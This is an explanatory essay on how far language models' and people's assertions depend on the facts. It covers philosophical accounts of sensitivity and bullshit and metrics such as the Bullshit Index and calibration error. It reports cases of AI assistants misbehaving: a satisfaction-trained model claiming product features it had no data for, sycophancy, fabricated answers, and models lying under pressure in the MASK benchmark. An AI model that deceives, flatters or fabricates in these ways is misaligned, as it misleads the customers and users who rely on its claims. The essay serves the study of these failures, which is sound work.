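# Degrees of truth-sensitivity in language models and human speakers

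## What does it mean for a speaker to be sensitive to truth?

Truth-sensitivity is the extent to which a speaker's assertions would differ if the facts differed. The speaker can be a person or a language model, the kind of program that writes the replies of ChatGPT and other AI assistants. The same speaker's truth-sensitivity can be high in one reply and almost absent in the next.

A customer asks an AI assistant on a shop's website at what temperature ethanol boils, and the assistant correctly answers about 78 °C at normal pressure. The customer then asks for a cheap phone with 5G. The assistant recommends the cheapest phone and says it supports 5G, although the 5G entry for that phone is blank in the product data available to the assistant. The chemistry answer traces back, through a long chain of textbooks and tables, to people who heated ethanol and read a thermometer. If ethanol boiled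 at 60 °C, the textbooks would have given that figure and so, very probably, would the assistant. No such chain connects the claim about 5G to the phone, and the assistant would have made that claim whether or not the phone supported 5G.

The sales half of this case follows an experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,200 shopping scenarios in which the assistant sees some or all of a table of product features and the customer sees only the price. For the cheapest of three products, the table showed the feature the customer wanted as present, showed it as absent, or gave no information about it. A second language model then classified what the assistant had claimed. When the table gave no information, Llama-3-8b claimed that the feature was present in 20.9% of cases. After further training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, it did so in 84.5%.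 Llama-3-8b is small and old by present standards, so one should not read these percentages as estimates for current assistants.

### Dependence on fact

The idea of sensitivity to truth comes from the theory of knowledge. Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, trace it to Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) and to earlier work by Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman. In its simple form, it says that a person knows something is true only if they would not believe it if it were false. Nozick added a second condition, that the person would believe it if it were true, and said that a belief meeting both conditions "tracks" the truth.

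Stated this way, the condition is all or nothing. Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, restates it in probabilities, which allows for degrees. For a speaker S and a statement p, her two conditions are:

P(S does not believe p, given that p is false) > s

P(S believes p, given that p is true) > t

Whoever evaluates the belief has to choose the thresholds s and t. Roush's conditions concern belief, but replacing "believes" with "asserts" makes them describe a speaker. In the shopping experiment, before the satisfaction training, Llama-3-8b claimed the feature in 87.5% of the cases where the table showed it as present and in 11.8% of those where the table showed it as absent, a gap of about 76 percentage points. Afterwards the two rates were 97.8% and 67.9%, a gap of about 30 points, so the claims still depended on the facts, but much less than before.

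Roush's version also settles which "what if" cases matter, by weighting each one by its probability. Someone looking at a tree would stop believing it was there if landscapers had hauled it away, but would still believe it if a freak cosmic ray had vaporised the tree and taken on its appearance. The cosmic ray case hardly counts because it is so improbable. For an assistant, the situations it is likely to meet in use matter most.

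Philosophers have criticized sensitivity mostly as a requirement for knowledge. The requirement implies, for example, that someone can know there is a table in the room without knowing that they are not a brain in a vat. A measure of how far speech depends on fact doesn't need to settle whether knowledge requires sensitivity, but it still has trouble with truths that could not have been otherwise. Seven times eight could not have been anything other than 56, so it makes no sense to ask what a speaker would say if it were. For logical truths, Roush looks at whether a person's beliefs respond properly to one another. For arithmetic, a rougher substitute is to vary the question and see whether the answers change as they should.

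Under the bare definition, a perfectly consistent liar, who denies every truth and affirms every falsehood, counts as sensitive to truth because the liar's statements depend entirely on the facts. Anyone who knew the liar's habit could recover the truth by reversing each statement. The direction of the dependence therefore matters as well as its strength. Roush's two conditions, when applied to assertion, capture this because the liar fails both.

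### Accuracy, honesty and caring about truth

Accuracy is the share of a speaker's statements that are true. A lucky guesser can be accurate, but philosophers widely agree that a lucky guess is not knowledge, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*. Accuracy can differ greatly from sensitivity to truth, as the retrained Llama-3-8b shows. When the product had the feature, the model was right 97.8% of the time, up from 87.5% before retraining. In a shop that stocked only 5G phones, the retrained model would therefore be more accurate than the original, even though its claims depend much less on what the phones can do.

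Honesty means saying what one believes. A doctor who learned from an outdated textbook may tell every patient exactly what she believes and still often be wrong.

A system's output can depend on the facts even if the system does not care about truth, as a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature. Sceptics have argued that a language model cannot really know anything because all it does is predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet people track the truth in some domains some of the time. The reply does not establish that language models track the truth, only that their training goal does not rule it out.

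The best-known account of speech produced without concern for truth is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, which calls such speech bullshit. A liar must think he knows the truth in order to steer his listener away from it, and to that extent he responds to the facts. A bullshitter needs no view about the facts and picks whatever statements suit his purpose. He hides that their truth is of no central interest to him, but the statements may still be true. Several philosophers have since applied the word to ChatGPT.

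### Two links

Facts affect what a speaker asserts through two links. The fact-to-belief link is how well the speaker's internal estimate of what is true follows the facts, and the belief-to-claim link is how well the speaker's assertions follow that estimate. In *Truth and Truthfulness*, Bernard Williams made a similar distinction for people between two virtues, Accuracy and Sincerity. His virtues are dispositions, whereas a link can be strong or weak whatever the speaker's character. A review in The New York Review of Books explains Accuracy, for example, as the disposition to take care over the evidence when forming beliefs.

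Either link can fail while the other holds. If a country elects a new president after a model's training has ended, a model without a search tool will name the predecessor when asked who holds the office. It reports its estimate faithfully, but the estimate is out of date. Only the belief-to-claim link failed in the shopping cases where the table plainly showed that the product lacked the feature. The retrained Llama-3-8b claimed the feature in 67.9% of them. Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model took to be true by asking it the question in multiple-choice form, and concluded that the training had made the model less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. The blank 5G entry in the opening case involves both links, because no fact reached the assistant and it spoke as if one had. A speaker with a sound belief-to-claim link would have said that it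 did not know.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured the two links separately. They define accuracy as how well a model's beliefs match the truth, and honesty as how well its statements under pressure to lie match its beliefs. Across 27 models, the amount of computation used in training correlated strongly with accuracy (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). The opposite signs are strong evidence that the two links are distinct. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the correlations don't establish what caused the differences. Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty to design decisions and fine-tuning.

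### How training produces a language model

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, the words "New Orleans is in" should lead to a high probability for "Louisiana" and a low one for "banana". To generate text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

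In pre-training, the first of two training phases, developers feed the model the opening of a passage, compare its prediction with the actual next word, and slightly adjust the model's internal numbers to make that word more probable. They repeat this over a large part of the internet. The procedure doesn't reward truth as such. But much human text was written by people who looked, measured and corrected one another, and a model that predicts such text well picks up much of what they found out.

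Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, describes this as an inherited constraint and names two limits. First, the corrections that shaped the text must have been based on the facts. Propaganda leaves patterns in text as stable as those of a scientific literature, and a model can learn them equally well. Second, a change in the world after training can't affect the model's answers unless a search tool, a sensor or a person supplies the new information.

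The second phase is post-training, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and the developers train the model to produce answers like those rated highly. Usually a second model learns to predict the ratings and then does most of the rating. This training can strengthen truth-sensitivity when raters can tell true answers from false ones, but otherwise it rewards whatever pleases them. The likely result is then sycophancy, the habit of changing or shading an answer to agree with or please the user. Reynolds treats sycophancy as accurate tracking of the wrong target, since the answers closely follow the rater's approval. Developers also train models against automatic checks, such as tests that run a piece of code or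 programs that verify a proof. These checks base the reward on something other than approval, but only for the questions they cover.

### What "belief" means for a model

Describing the link between a model's beliefs and its claims requires a definition of belief. Here, a model's belief is the probability it gives to a statement, as researchers infer it from the model's answers or internal activity. This definition does not imply that the model has a mind.

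Economists can pay people for forecasts under rules that lower their expected payment if they misreport their confidence. Researchers can't pay a language model, so they use other methods. Liang and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to the first token of its reply to a multiple-choice question. Ren and colleagues asked a model the same question three times in neutral terms, added two indirect yes-or-no questions, and credited the model with a belief only if the answers agreed. Researchers also train probes, which are simple classifiers that tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity rather than its answers.

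It is an open question whether any of these readings should be called a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements, which a model can meet to varying degrees: the internal signal should be accurate, cohere across related statements, work uniformly across subjects, and help produce the model's output. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence but find the evidence inconclusive, and they warn that the usual experimental techniques may fail to measure such confidence even if it exists. This matters for any charge of dishonesty, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint statement on research needs, defines as stating what the system "believes" to be false. The statement acknowledges that this definition cannot be applied when researchers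 cannot tell what the system takes to be true. Truth-sensitivity as a whole is easier to study in this respect, because researchers can vary the facts and observe how the assertions change without measuring the system's internal states.

### Domains, contexts and profiles

The shop assistant did well on ethanol and badly on the phone, but both the domain and the context changed between the questions. The domain is the subject area, such as medicine, arithmetic or party politics. The context is the situation in which the speaker answers, including the audience, instructions, incentives and stakes. We can't tell from the two replies alone whether the assistant answers poorly about phones or answers poorly when it has something to sell. To find out, we would have to ask about the same blank entry again when no sale is involved, for example on behalf of a clerk checking the stock list.

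A person's sensitivity to truth also varies with the situation. An accountant who is scrupulous about a tax return may be careless with the facts when telling a story at dinner. Frankfurt thought bullshit was unavoidable whenever people have to talk about things they don't know about, and he pointed to the common conviction that citizens in a democracy should have opinions about everything. On that view, the same person will bullshit more or less depending on the topic and who is asking.

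A single score for truth-sensitivity would hide how it varies across domains and contexts, whereas a profile reports it for each one. Two assistants with the same average could have opposite profiles, one dependable on drug doses and useless on election law, the other the reverse. A nurse would want to know which one was dependable on doses. Reynolds uses "truth-tracking profile" for a related idea, a record of the routes by which facts can constrain or correct a model together with its tools. Different routes dominate in different domains, such as proof in mathematics and calibrated instruments in the laboratory, which is one reason to expect scores to differ by domain too.

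We can then ask how the profiles of language models differ from those of people, whose own regard for truth is partial, and how much truth-sensitivity is enough for a given purpose. In Roush's account, the threshold s depends on how bad it would be to accept something false, and t on how bad it would be to miss something true. A wrong claim about 5G costs the shop a refund, while a wrong claim about a drug dose can kill someone, so there is no reason to use the same threshold for both.

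## Is indifference to truth all or nothing?

A profile makes sense only if a speaker can be more or less sensitive to truth. Some philosophers reject this for language models and hold that a model is indifferent to truth in everything it writes, including its correct answers. "ChatGPT is bullshit", a 2024 article by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, is the best-known statement of this view. Others think that indifference varies with the question or with how engineers built the system. The two sides disagree both about models and about whether "indifferent" describes a speaker's motives or the connection between its statements and the facts.

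### The case for total indifference

The argument of Hicks, Humphries and Slater has four premises:

1. A language model works by estimating which words are likely to come next, and its makers built it to produce text that reads as if a person had written it.
2. Text can be convincing without being true, so a system built to produce convincing text does not aim at truth.
3. A speaker that does not aim at truth is indifferent to it.
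4. Whatever a speaker says with indifference to its truth is bullshit.

It follows that all of a model's output is bullshit, including both "The capital of France is Paris" and the court cases that ChatGPT invented for a lawyer's brief.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater support the third premise by arguing that if the model has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, its design is the best guide to them, and it is designed to produce likely continuations of a text. True sentences are often likely, because people write the truth more often than chance would produce it, but on this view the truth of the output is a by-product. Human bullshitters are also right more often than chance, since some truth makes them more convincing.

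Lacking intentions is not enough to make something a bullshitter, since rocks lack them too. ChatGPT can be accused of bullshit because it also produces sentences that look like someone's statements, and its makers designed it to make them convincing.

Frankfurt's essay describes bullshit in two slightly different ways, which Hicks, Humphries and Slater turn into two kinds. In one description, a lack of concern for truth is enough. In the other, the bullshitter must also try to deceive his audience about what he is up to (Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post about their article, quotes this description). Soft bullshit involves no intention to mislead anyone about the speaker's agenda, and hard bullshit does. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

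Hard bullshit requires something like an intention, and "ChatGPT is bullshit" suggests two ways a language model could have one. The first is that training selected the system for passing as an ordinary conversational partner, much as natural selection gives an organ its function. The second, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that we may attribute intentions to any system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The paper acknowledges that both suggestions rest on disputed views of the mind.

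The first two premises describe pre-training better than they describe a finished assistant. When developers reward a model only for proofs that a checking program accepts, they select for more than plausibility. If selection can give a model the function of passing for a person, it can also give a model the function of producing valid proofs. By the argument from selection, a model could then be indifferent to truth in some domains but not in others.

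### Rewarding satisfaction

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues instead that post-training makes models indifferent to truth. People who rate answers tend to prefer full, confident and polite ones, and they mark down "I don't know". RLHF therefore rewards user satisfaction, while truth "carries no gradient". A gradient is the direction in which training adjusts a model's internal numbers, so DeVilling means that nothing in this training pushes the model towards truth.

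DeVilling describes, for example, an exchange from October 2024 in which a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo. The model answered 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that it had no live data, it apologised and admitted it should not have given a time. DeVilling reads the first reply as a fabrication that the reward encouraged. A single exchange cannot establish the cause, and the apology may itself have been sycophancy.

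Truth affects the reward in RLHF wherever raters can recognise it, so "no gradient" is too strong as a general description. DeVilling also reports that training which explicitly rewards "I don't know" makes models more truthful, although users then find them less helpful. The proposed remedy is to reward confidence when the evidence justifies it. If a different reward would remove the indifference, then the indifference comes from one way of training rather than from language models as such. A reward that gives truth a little weight should also reduce the indifference a little.

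DeVilling's distinction between calibration and humility also suggests that indifference to truth comes in degrees. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose it is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer flatly, the user has no warning that three in ten are wrong. Its internal estimates still carry useful information about its reliability, so calling it simply indifferent to truth would obscure how it differs from a model whose confidence is unrelated to its accuracy.

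### What a listener can infer

Landes (2025) takes the categorical view in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, arguing that a model does not care about being right, even when it correctly names the capital of Canada, because "There's nothing there to do the caring."

Landes then argues that bullshit, unlike a lie, has no connection to the truth. A friend who always understates how long he slept is like the consistent liar. If he says three hours, a listener who knows his habit can infer that he slept longer. But if the friend has no idea how long he slept and says three hours because it sounds low, the listener can infer nothing. Landes therefore advises people to use language models only for things they can check for themselves, such as computer code they can run or a moral argument they can assess.

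We can apply this contrast to the shopping experiment, because what a listener can infer from a statement depends on how often the speaker makes it when it is true and when it is false. Suppose that half of the cheap phones have 5G, and leave aside those with blank entries. Before the satisfaction training, Llama-3-8b's rates were 87.5% when the feature was present and 11.8% when it was absent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a phone has 5G, given that the model claims it does, is

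0.875 / (0.875 + 0.118) ≈ 0.88

After the training, when the two rates were 97.8% and 67.9%, it is

0.978 / (0.978 + 0.679) ≈ 0.59

A claim with no connection to the truth would have left the probability at 0.50. The retrained model comes close to that, while the original is far from it. Both versions work by predicting the next word, and presumably neither cares about the truth. So Landes's premise about caring does not establish his conclusion about inference. His practical advice may still be sound, since a customer who hears one confident claim usually cannot know these rates.

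### Indifference to one question at a time

One definition of bullshit for machines looks at the system's procedure instead of the speaker's attitude. A system bullshits if it answers a request for facts without having assessed whether the answer is true. This definition is meant to avoid a worry about the soft kind of bullshit, which is that if a model has no intentions, perhaps it does not say anything, just as wind in the trees can make a sound like "shh" without telling anyone to be quiet. Even then, we can ask whether the model checks its output.

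A model that simply continues the text bullshits by this standard, but engineers can add a check. A second model can compare a draft answer with reference texts before the user sees it, or the system can pass a calculation to a mathematics program. When asked in October 2023 to describe the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond, ChatGPT invented a garden party in the summer of 1992, with photographers present. A month later, given the same prompt, it pointed out that there was no record of such an incident. We do not know what changed, and two replies do not show a stable pattern, but they illustrate the possibility that a model that sometimes bullshits does not always have to.

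This definition requires only that a system check its answers. A system that checked them against a propaganda site would meet the definition, because it doesn't require reliable sources. A model that correctly gave the boiling point of ethanol from its training alone would not, even though its answer depends on the facts. A check matters for truth-sensitivity only if different facts would have led to a different result.

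Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, return to their 2017 account, which ties indifference to particular questions. They treat a conversation as a joint inquiry into "questions under discussion", such as when the bus leaves or how cold it is outside. Their 2017 definition, quoted in Cova (2024), *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, is roughly that a speaker bullshits relative to a question if she answers it without being concerned to give an answer that her evidence suggests is true, or one that it suggests is false. The second half is meant to exclude ordinary liars, who want the listener to accept a particular answer that they believe is false.

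On this account, a doctor can be careful about the dose of a drug and, a minute later, bullshit about wine. A speaker is either indifferent to the truth on a given question or not, but the share of questions on which they are indifferent can be anywhere from none to all. The account therefore allows a profile of a person's indifference across questions without requiring degrees of concern on any single question.

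### Bullshitters who take care over the facts

A speaker can also bullshit while taking care to say only true things, and so without being indifferent to truth. The philosopher Thomas Carson describes a politician who is asked whether she would nominate Supreme Court justices who support *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States. She opposes abortion but does not want to lose voters who disagree. She replies that many factors matter in a nomination and that the Court is a venerable institution. Her answer still seems to be bullshit, even though she avoids saying anything false.

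Stokke and Fallis can accommodate this case, because the politician is not concerned with answering the question. Cova offers examples of people who do answer the question. A restaurant menu lists fish and potatoes as a "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree". A job applicant who spent two months typing survey answers into a spreadsheet says he was responsible for data management and integrity. Cova calls this truth-tracking bullshit. The menu's author would never have used that name for venison, and the applicant worded his claim so that nobody could call it a lie.

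Cova concludes that bullshit is a feature of the claim, not of the process behind it. On this definition, a claim is bullshit if it seems interesting at first but proves not to be on closer inspection. Even for those who reject the definition, there is a problem with the fourth premise of the categorical argument, which was meant to express what bullshit is. A menu can be highly sensitive to the facts about dinner and still be bullshit. "Bullshit" is therefore a poor name for the lowest degree of truth-sensitivity.

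Examples are unlikely to settle whether indifference to truth is all or nothing. As Briciu points out, philosophers disagree about which cases count as bullshit, including evasive answers like the politician's, so they cannot choose between theories just by checking which one fits the cases. It helps to ask what we want to conclude from calling a speaker indifferent.

### Tracking and caring

Those who think indifference to truth is all or nothing can accept that a model's statements depend on the facts and reply that this doesn't amount to caring about the truth, since a thermometer's reading also depends on the temperature without the thermometer caring whether it is accurate.

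Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right about the thermometer, but we still rely on its reading. If "indifferent" means only that a system has no concerns, then thermometers are indifferent to temperature, and we can't infer from this whether to believe them. They want their argument to be useful in practice, and expect that people who think of a chatbot as a bullshitter will be better at predicting when it will convey falsehoods. This works well for the blank 5G entry, but it does less to explain why the same assistant would get the boiling point of ethanol right. To explain that, we need to know how the facts reached the model.

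Two of Stokke and Fallis's examples show how far motives and dependence can diverge in people. Jerry would rather watch television than go to Ben's house for dinner, so he tells Ben he is having dinner with his mother. Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella, so she tells him it always rains in Chicago at that time of year, although she believes the opposite. Both are lying. To decide whether either is also bullshitting, Stokke and Fallis explore a test on which the truth does not guide a speaker if she would make the statement for the same reasons whether or not she believed it. Louise would talk about the rain to sell the umbrella in either case. If Jerry really were having dinner with his mother, he would say so because it was true. On this test, Louise is both lying and bullshitting, and Jerry is only lying. Stokke and Fallis propose this tentatively and consider the objection that Louise,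 too, might have spoken for the sake of the truth if she had believed what she said.

In both cases, the listener learns nothing about the matter from what he hears. If Jerry wants to stay at home, he will tell Ben about dinner with the mother whether or not there is one. Jerry's reasons respond to the truth, but Ben hears the same thing either way. Louise will likewise tell Tom that it always rains in Chicago, whatever she believes about the weather.

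Judging a speaker's character therefore requires evidence of the speaker's reasons. The charge of hard bullshit requires it too, as does an accusation of lying, because a liar must believe that what he says is false. But someone deciding whether to believe a statement needs to know only how the facts affect whether it is made. A theory of the assistant's motives helps a customer who wants to know whether the phone has 5G only if it helps predict when the assistant will be wrong.

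Knowing a speaker's motives helps predict what they will do in unfamiliar situations. A thermometer in direct sunlight will keep reading too high, while a person who cares about the air temperature will notice the sun and move the thermometer into the shade. A system's past test results are weaker evidence of how well it will track the facts in cases unlike those tests if nothing in the system responds to the difference.

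### Are people any different?

People's concern for truth is partial too. Cova imagines John, who watches a television documentary, trusts it as he generally trusts documentaries, and repeats its claims in conversation. John checks the claim that homeopathy doesn't work no more carefully than he would have checked a claim that it cures cancer. Cova thinks most people accept and share most claims with about this much care. If taking so little care were enough to make a claim bullshit, most of what people say would be bullshit and the word would be useless.

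This suggests an argument from parity. We do not call a person a bullshitter outright if she is careful about some subjects and careless about others. Language models' statements also depend closely on the facts in some domains and loosely in others, so we should not call the models bullshitters outright either.

One objection is that the pharmacist's uneven record and the model's have different causes. A pharmacist may care about the truth when she discusses doses but not when she gossips. On the categorical view, a model doesn't care about the truth on either subject and had better text to learn from on one of them. If so, the parity argument fails as an argument about motives, but it still holds for judgements that rest on dependence alone. If the pharmacist's patchy record is no reason to disregard what she says about doses, then a model's equally patchy record is no reason to disregard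 it on the subjects where it does well.

In another of Cova's examples, a scientist wants a Nobel Prize more than he wants the truth, but he examines his evidence scrupulously because he knows that his theories must be true to win it. It would be odd to call him a bullshitter, or to say the same of a student who gives correct answers in an exam only to get a good grade. Someone can be concerned with truth without valuing it for its own sake. So giving true answers because training rewarded them is not enough to make a model a bullshitter. The objection has to be that the model has no motives of any kind, and its record of true and false answers cannot settle that.

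Another difference is that a person can extend her concern for truth to a new subject when she sees a reason to. If the pharmacist learns that a newspaper will print her gossip tomorrow under her name, she will probably check it or take it back. She doesn't need retraining to do this, because she understands that something now depends on whether the story is true and can apply the habits she already uses for doses. A person's profile of truth-sensitivity at one moment therefore understates how careful she could be if she had a reason.

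Models can do something that looks similar. A model with a search tool can look up a claim when a user asks it to make sure, without any further training. Researchers could test whether it would do so unasked, on an unfamiliar subject where the stakes called for it. They could tell a speaker that a claim matters, in a domain where training did not specially reward accuracy, and see whether the speaker's assertions then follow the facts more closely. People would not always pass this test either. A model that passed might still not be acting for reasons in the sense philosophers intend, but its users could rely on it much as they rely on the pharmacist.

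### "Tall", "full" and "dry"

Some of the disagreement comes from how the words work. The linguist Christopher Kennedy distinguishes adjectives such as "tall", whose standard depends on context, from adjectives such as "full", whose standard is a fixed point on a scale. A tall child may be shorter than a short basketball player, but a glass is full when it can hold no more, whatever other glasses contain. The fixed point can also be at the bottom of the scale. A towel is wet if it has any water in it and dry only if it has none.

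"Indifferent" seems to work like "dry". "Completely indifferent" sounds as natural as "completely dry", while "completely tall" sounds wrong, and a person who cares a little about something is not, strictly speaking, indifferent to it. So indifference may well be all or nothing. But concern for truth, or dependence on it, could still come in degrees, just as some wet towels are wetter than others.

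"Truth-sensitive" is harder to classify, but in practice it works more like "tall" than like "full" or "wet". Its standard varies with context and is higher for a pharmacist than for someone telling a story at dinner. The phrase "truth-sensitive enough to check the stock list" makes the standard explicit by naming the purpose. The scale does have a top, where a speaker always asserts a statement if it is true and never if it is false. But if the word required reaching the top, as "full" does, hardly any person or model would count as truth-sensitive about anything. If it required only a slight degree, as "wet" does, the retrained Llama-3-8b would count, because its claims still depended slightly on the product table, and the word would be no use to the customer.

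The scale also has a point of zero dependence, where a speaker makes a claim equally often whether it is true or false. This is the only kind of indifference that affects what a listener can learn. The categorical argument works only if every language model is at that point on every question, and even the retrained shop assistant was not.

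## How can degrees of truth-sensitivity be measured?

Researchers have four main ways to measure how much a speaker's claims depend on the truth. The Bullshit Index compares claims with beliefs, and calibration error compares confidence with accuracy. Overclaiming tests use questions about things that don't exist, and counterfactual tests change the facts. The four can give different results for the same speaker because they measure different links between facts, beliefs and claims.

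### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues designed the Bullshit Index to measure the belief-to-claim link. For each statement in a set, the researcher records the model's belief p, a probability between 0 and 1, and its claim y, which is 1 if the model says the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. The index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here r is the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient when one of the two variables has only two values:

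r(p, y) = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

In this formula, μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model affirmed, μ₀ is the average belief in those it denied, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it affirmed. An index near 0 means claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means they are almost unrelated.

Suppose an assistant gives six medical statements the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It affirms the first three and denies the rest. In a sales setting, it gives six statements about products the same probabilities, but affirms all except the last. The standard deviation of the probabilities is 0.311 in both settings.

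| Setting | Affirmed | μ₁ | μ₀ | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 3 of 6 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Sales | 5 of 6 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Both pooled | 8 of 12 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The pooled figure of 0.26 understates how truth-sensitive the assistant is with medical questions and overstates how truth-sensitive it is with retail customers.

The medical score is not exactly zero because yes-or-no claims cannot fully match graded beliefs. If the assistant were perfectly sincere, its beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it affirmed everything above 0.5, its index would still be 0.13. Statisticians call this kind of shortfall attenuation. The paper *smartcor* (2026), on choosing between correlation methods, explains that attenuation gets worse as a variable has fewer categories.

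The sales score has a less obvious flaw. The assistant still strictly affirms every statement to which it gives a probability of at least 0.2, so its claims depend entirely on its beliefs, but the threshold is very low. With a hundred evenly spaced beliefs and only the lowest one denied, the index would reach 0.83. Lopsided splits generally weaken correlations. In a simulation in *The Sources of Statistical Bias Series* (2021), dividing 10,000 cases so that only 12 fell on one side left a correlation of just 0.04 with a second variable. A high index can therefore mean either that claims don't depend on beliefs or that almost every belief is above the threshold. The difference matters to a customer, who can learn a lot when a speaker with a low threshold does, on rare occasions, deny something.

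The index is undefined for a speaker who says yes to everything, which is the plainest case of claims that don't depend on belief. If the assistant affirmed all six statements, for example, there would be no denied statements to average. A consistent liar who denied the first three statements and affirmed the others would score 0.04, the same as the sincere medical assistant, because the formula drops the sign of the correlation. Liang and colleagues inspect the sign separately for this reason. The index also doesn't measure whether claims are true, so a doctor who believes an outdated textbook and faithfully repeats it would score close to zero.

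The spread of beliefs also affects the index. Suppose a speaker affirms each statement with a probability equal to their belief in it. If half the beliefs are 0.9 and half are 0.1, the expected correlation is 0.8 and the index is 0.2. If half are 0.6 and half are 0.4, the correlation falls to 0.2 and the index rises to 0.8, even though the speaker follows the same rule. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) found a similar problem in tests of audio quality, where correlations within a narrow band of quality differed markedly from those for the full range. Comparing the index between an easy domain and an uncertain one can therefore mislead.

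This may have happened in one of Liang and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o 0.987 on scenarios in which the assistant had received bad news about a product, such as that an investment fund was risky. (The correlations printed beside these scores, −0.48 and −0.13, don't fit the formula, which requires absolute values of 0.048 and 0.013.) All the statements in this test were true within their scenarios. If the models gave nearly all of them a high probability, their beliefs varied too little for the claims to track them closely. The test also recorded only whether the assistant had explicitly disclosed the bad news, so an omission counted the same as a denial. The two scores are therefore weak evidence that the models were indifferent to what they believed.

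### Reading the belief

Every score on the index also depends on how the researcher interprets p. In the shopping scenarios, Liang and colleagues took first-token probabilities from a multiple-choice question that offered only "yes" and "no". When the product data were blank, the model still had to divide its probability between the two, so a value of 0.5 could mean either ignorance or evenly balanced evidence. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

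Different methods of reading a model's beliefs can give different results. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared answer probabilities with probes in two early models. On a set of true and false factual statements, GPT-J's answer probabilities picked the right answer 50.4% of the time, and a probe of its internal activity did so 71.0% of the time. On yes-or-no questions taken from web searches, the figures were close, at 61.8% and 62.5%. For the factual statements, an index computed from the probe could therefore differ substantially from one computed from the answer probabilities, even though the model's claims were the same. However, the probes were trained on labelled examples, while the model answered without such training.

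Another approach is to ask the model how sure it is. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, ask for two ratings of each answer on a ten-step scale. Belief, b, is how likely the answer is to be correct, and commitment, c, is how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. They then take the gap:

Γ = c − b

A model that reports a commitment of 0.85 and a belief of 0.25 has a gap of 0.60. Unlike the Bullshit Index, this measure works for a single answer and shows whether the model claims more or less than it believes. A model instructed to deceive might distort its ratings as well as its answer, so Asad and colleagues also show the finished answer to the same model in a fresh conversation, without the original instructions, and ask again how likely the answer is to be correct. They caution that such self-reports do not directly establish an internal belief, or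 that the model would stand by its answer if challenged. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) also asks about neighbouring facts, on the reasoning that a model with a well-founded belief should answer related questions correctly.

### Calibration error

Calibration error measures how far a speaker's confidence departs from the share of its answers that prove correct. The researcher sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight:

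Calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |share correct in g − average confidence in g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.00 |

Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08, which means its confidence differs from its accuracy by eight percentage points on average.

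Calibration error computed from the model's internal probabilities concerns the fact-to-belief link, while error computed from its words may come from that link or from the belief-to-claim link. The well-calibrated model that is right 70% of the time but states every answer flatly has an internal calibration error of zero. If we count a flat statement as 100% confidence, the error in its speech is 0.30, all of which arises between belief and claim. Researchers need both figures to tell which link is at fault.

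Good calibration does not guarantee useful answers. The assistant in the table got 68 of its 100 answers right. If it had stated 68% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero. But its confidence would not have depended on the facts of any particular question, so a user could no longer tell its stronger answers from its weaker ones.

Pooling can also hide calibration errors. Suppose an assistant is 70% confident in every answer and answers equal numbers of questions on arithmetic and law. It gets 90% right in arithmetic and 50% in law. Its calibration error is 0.20 within each subject but zero when the subjects are pooled, because underconfidence in arithmetic cancels overconfidence in law. Real models can also be unevenly calibrated. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-J's answer probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on science exam questions but poorly calibrated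 on their two other question sets.

Small groups of answers inflate the error. A perfectly calibrated speaker who is 70% confident in each of ten answers will get exactly seven right only about 27% of the time. Otherwise, chance alone produces a difference between confidence and accuracy, and these differences add up instead of cancelling because the formula ignores their sign.

### Overclaiming tests

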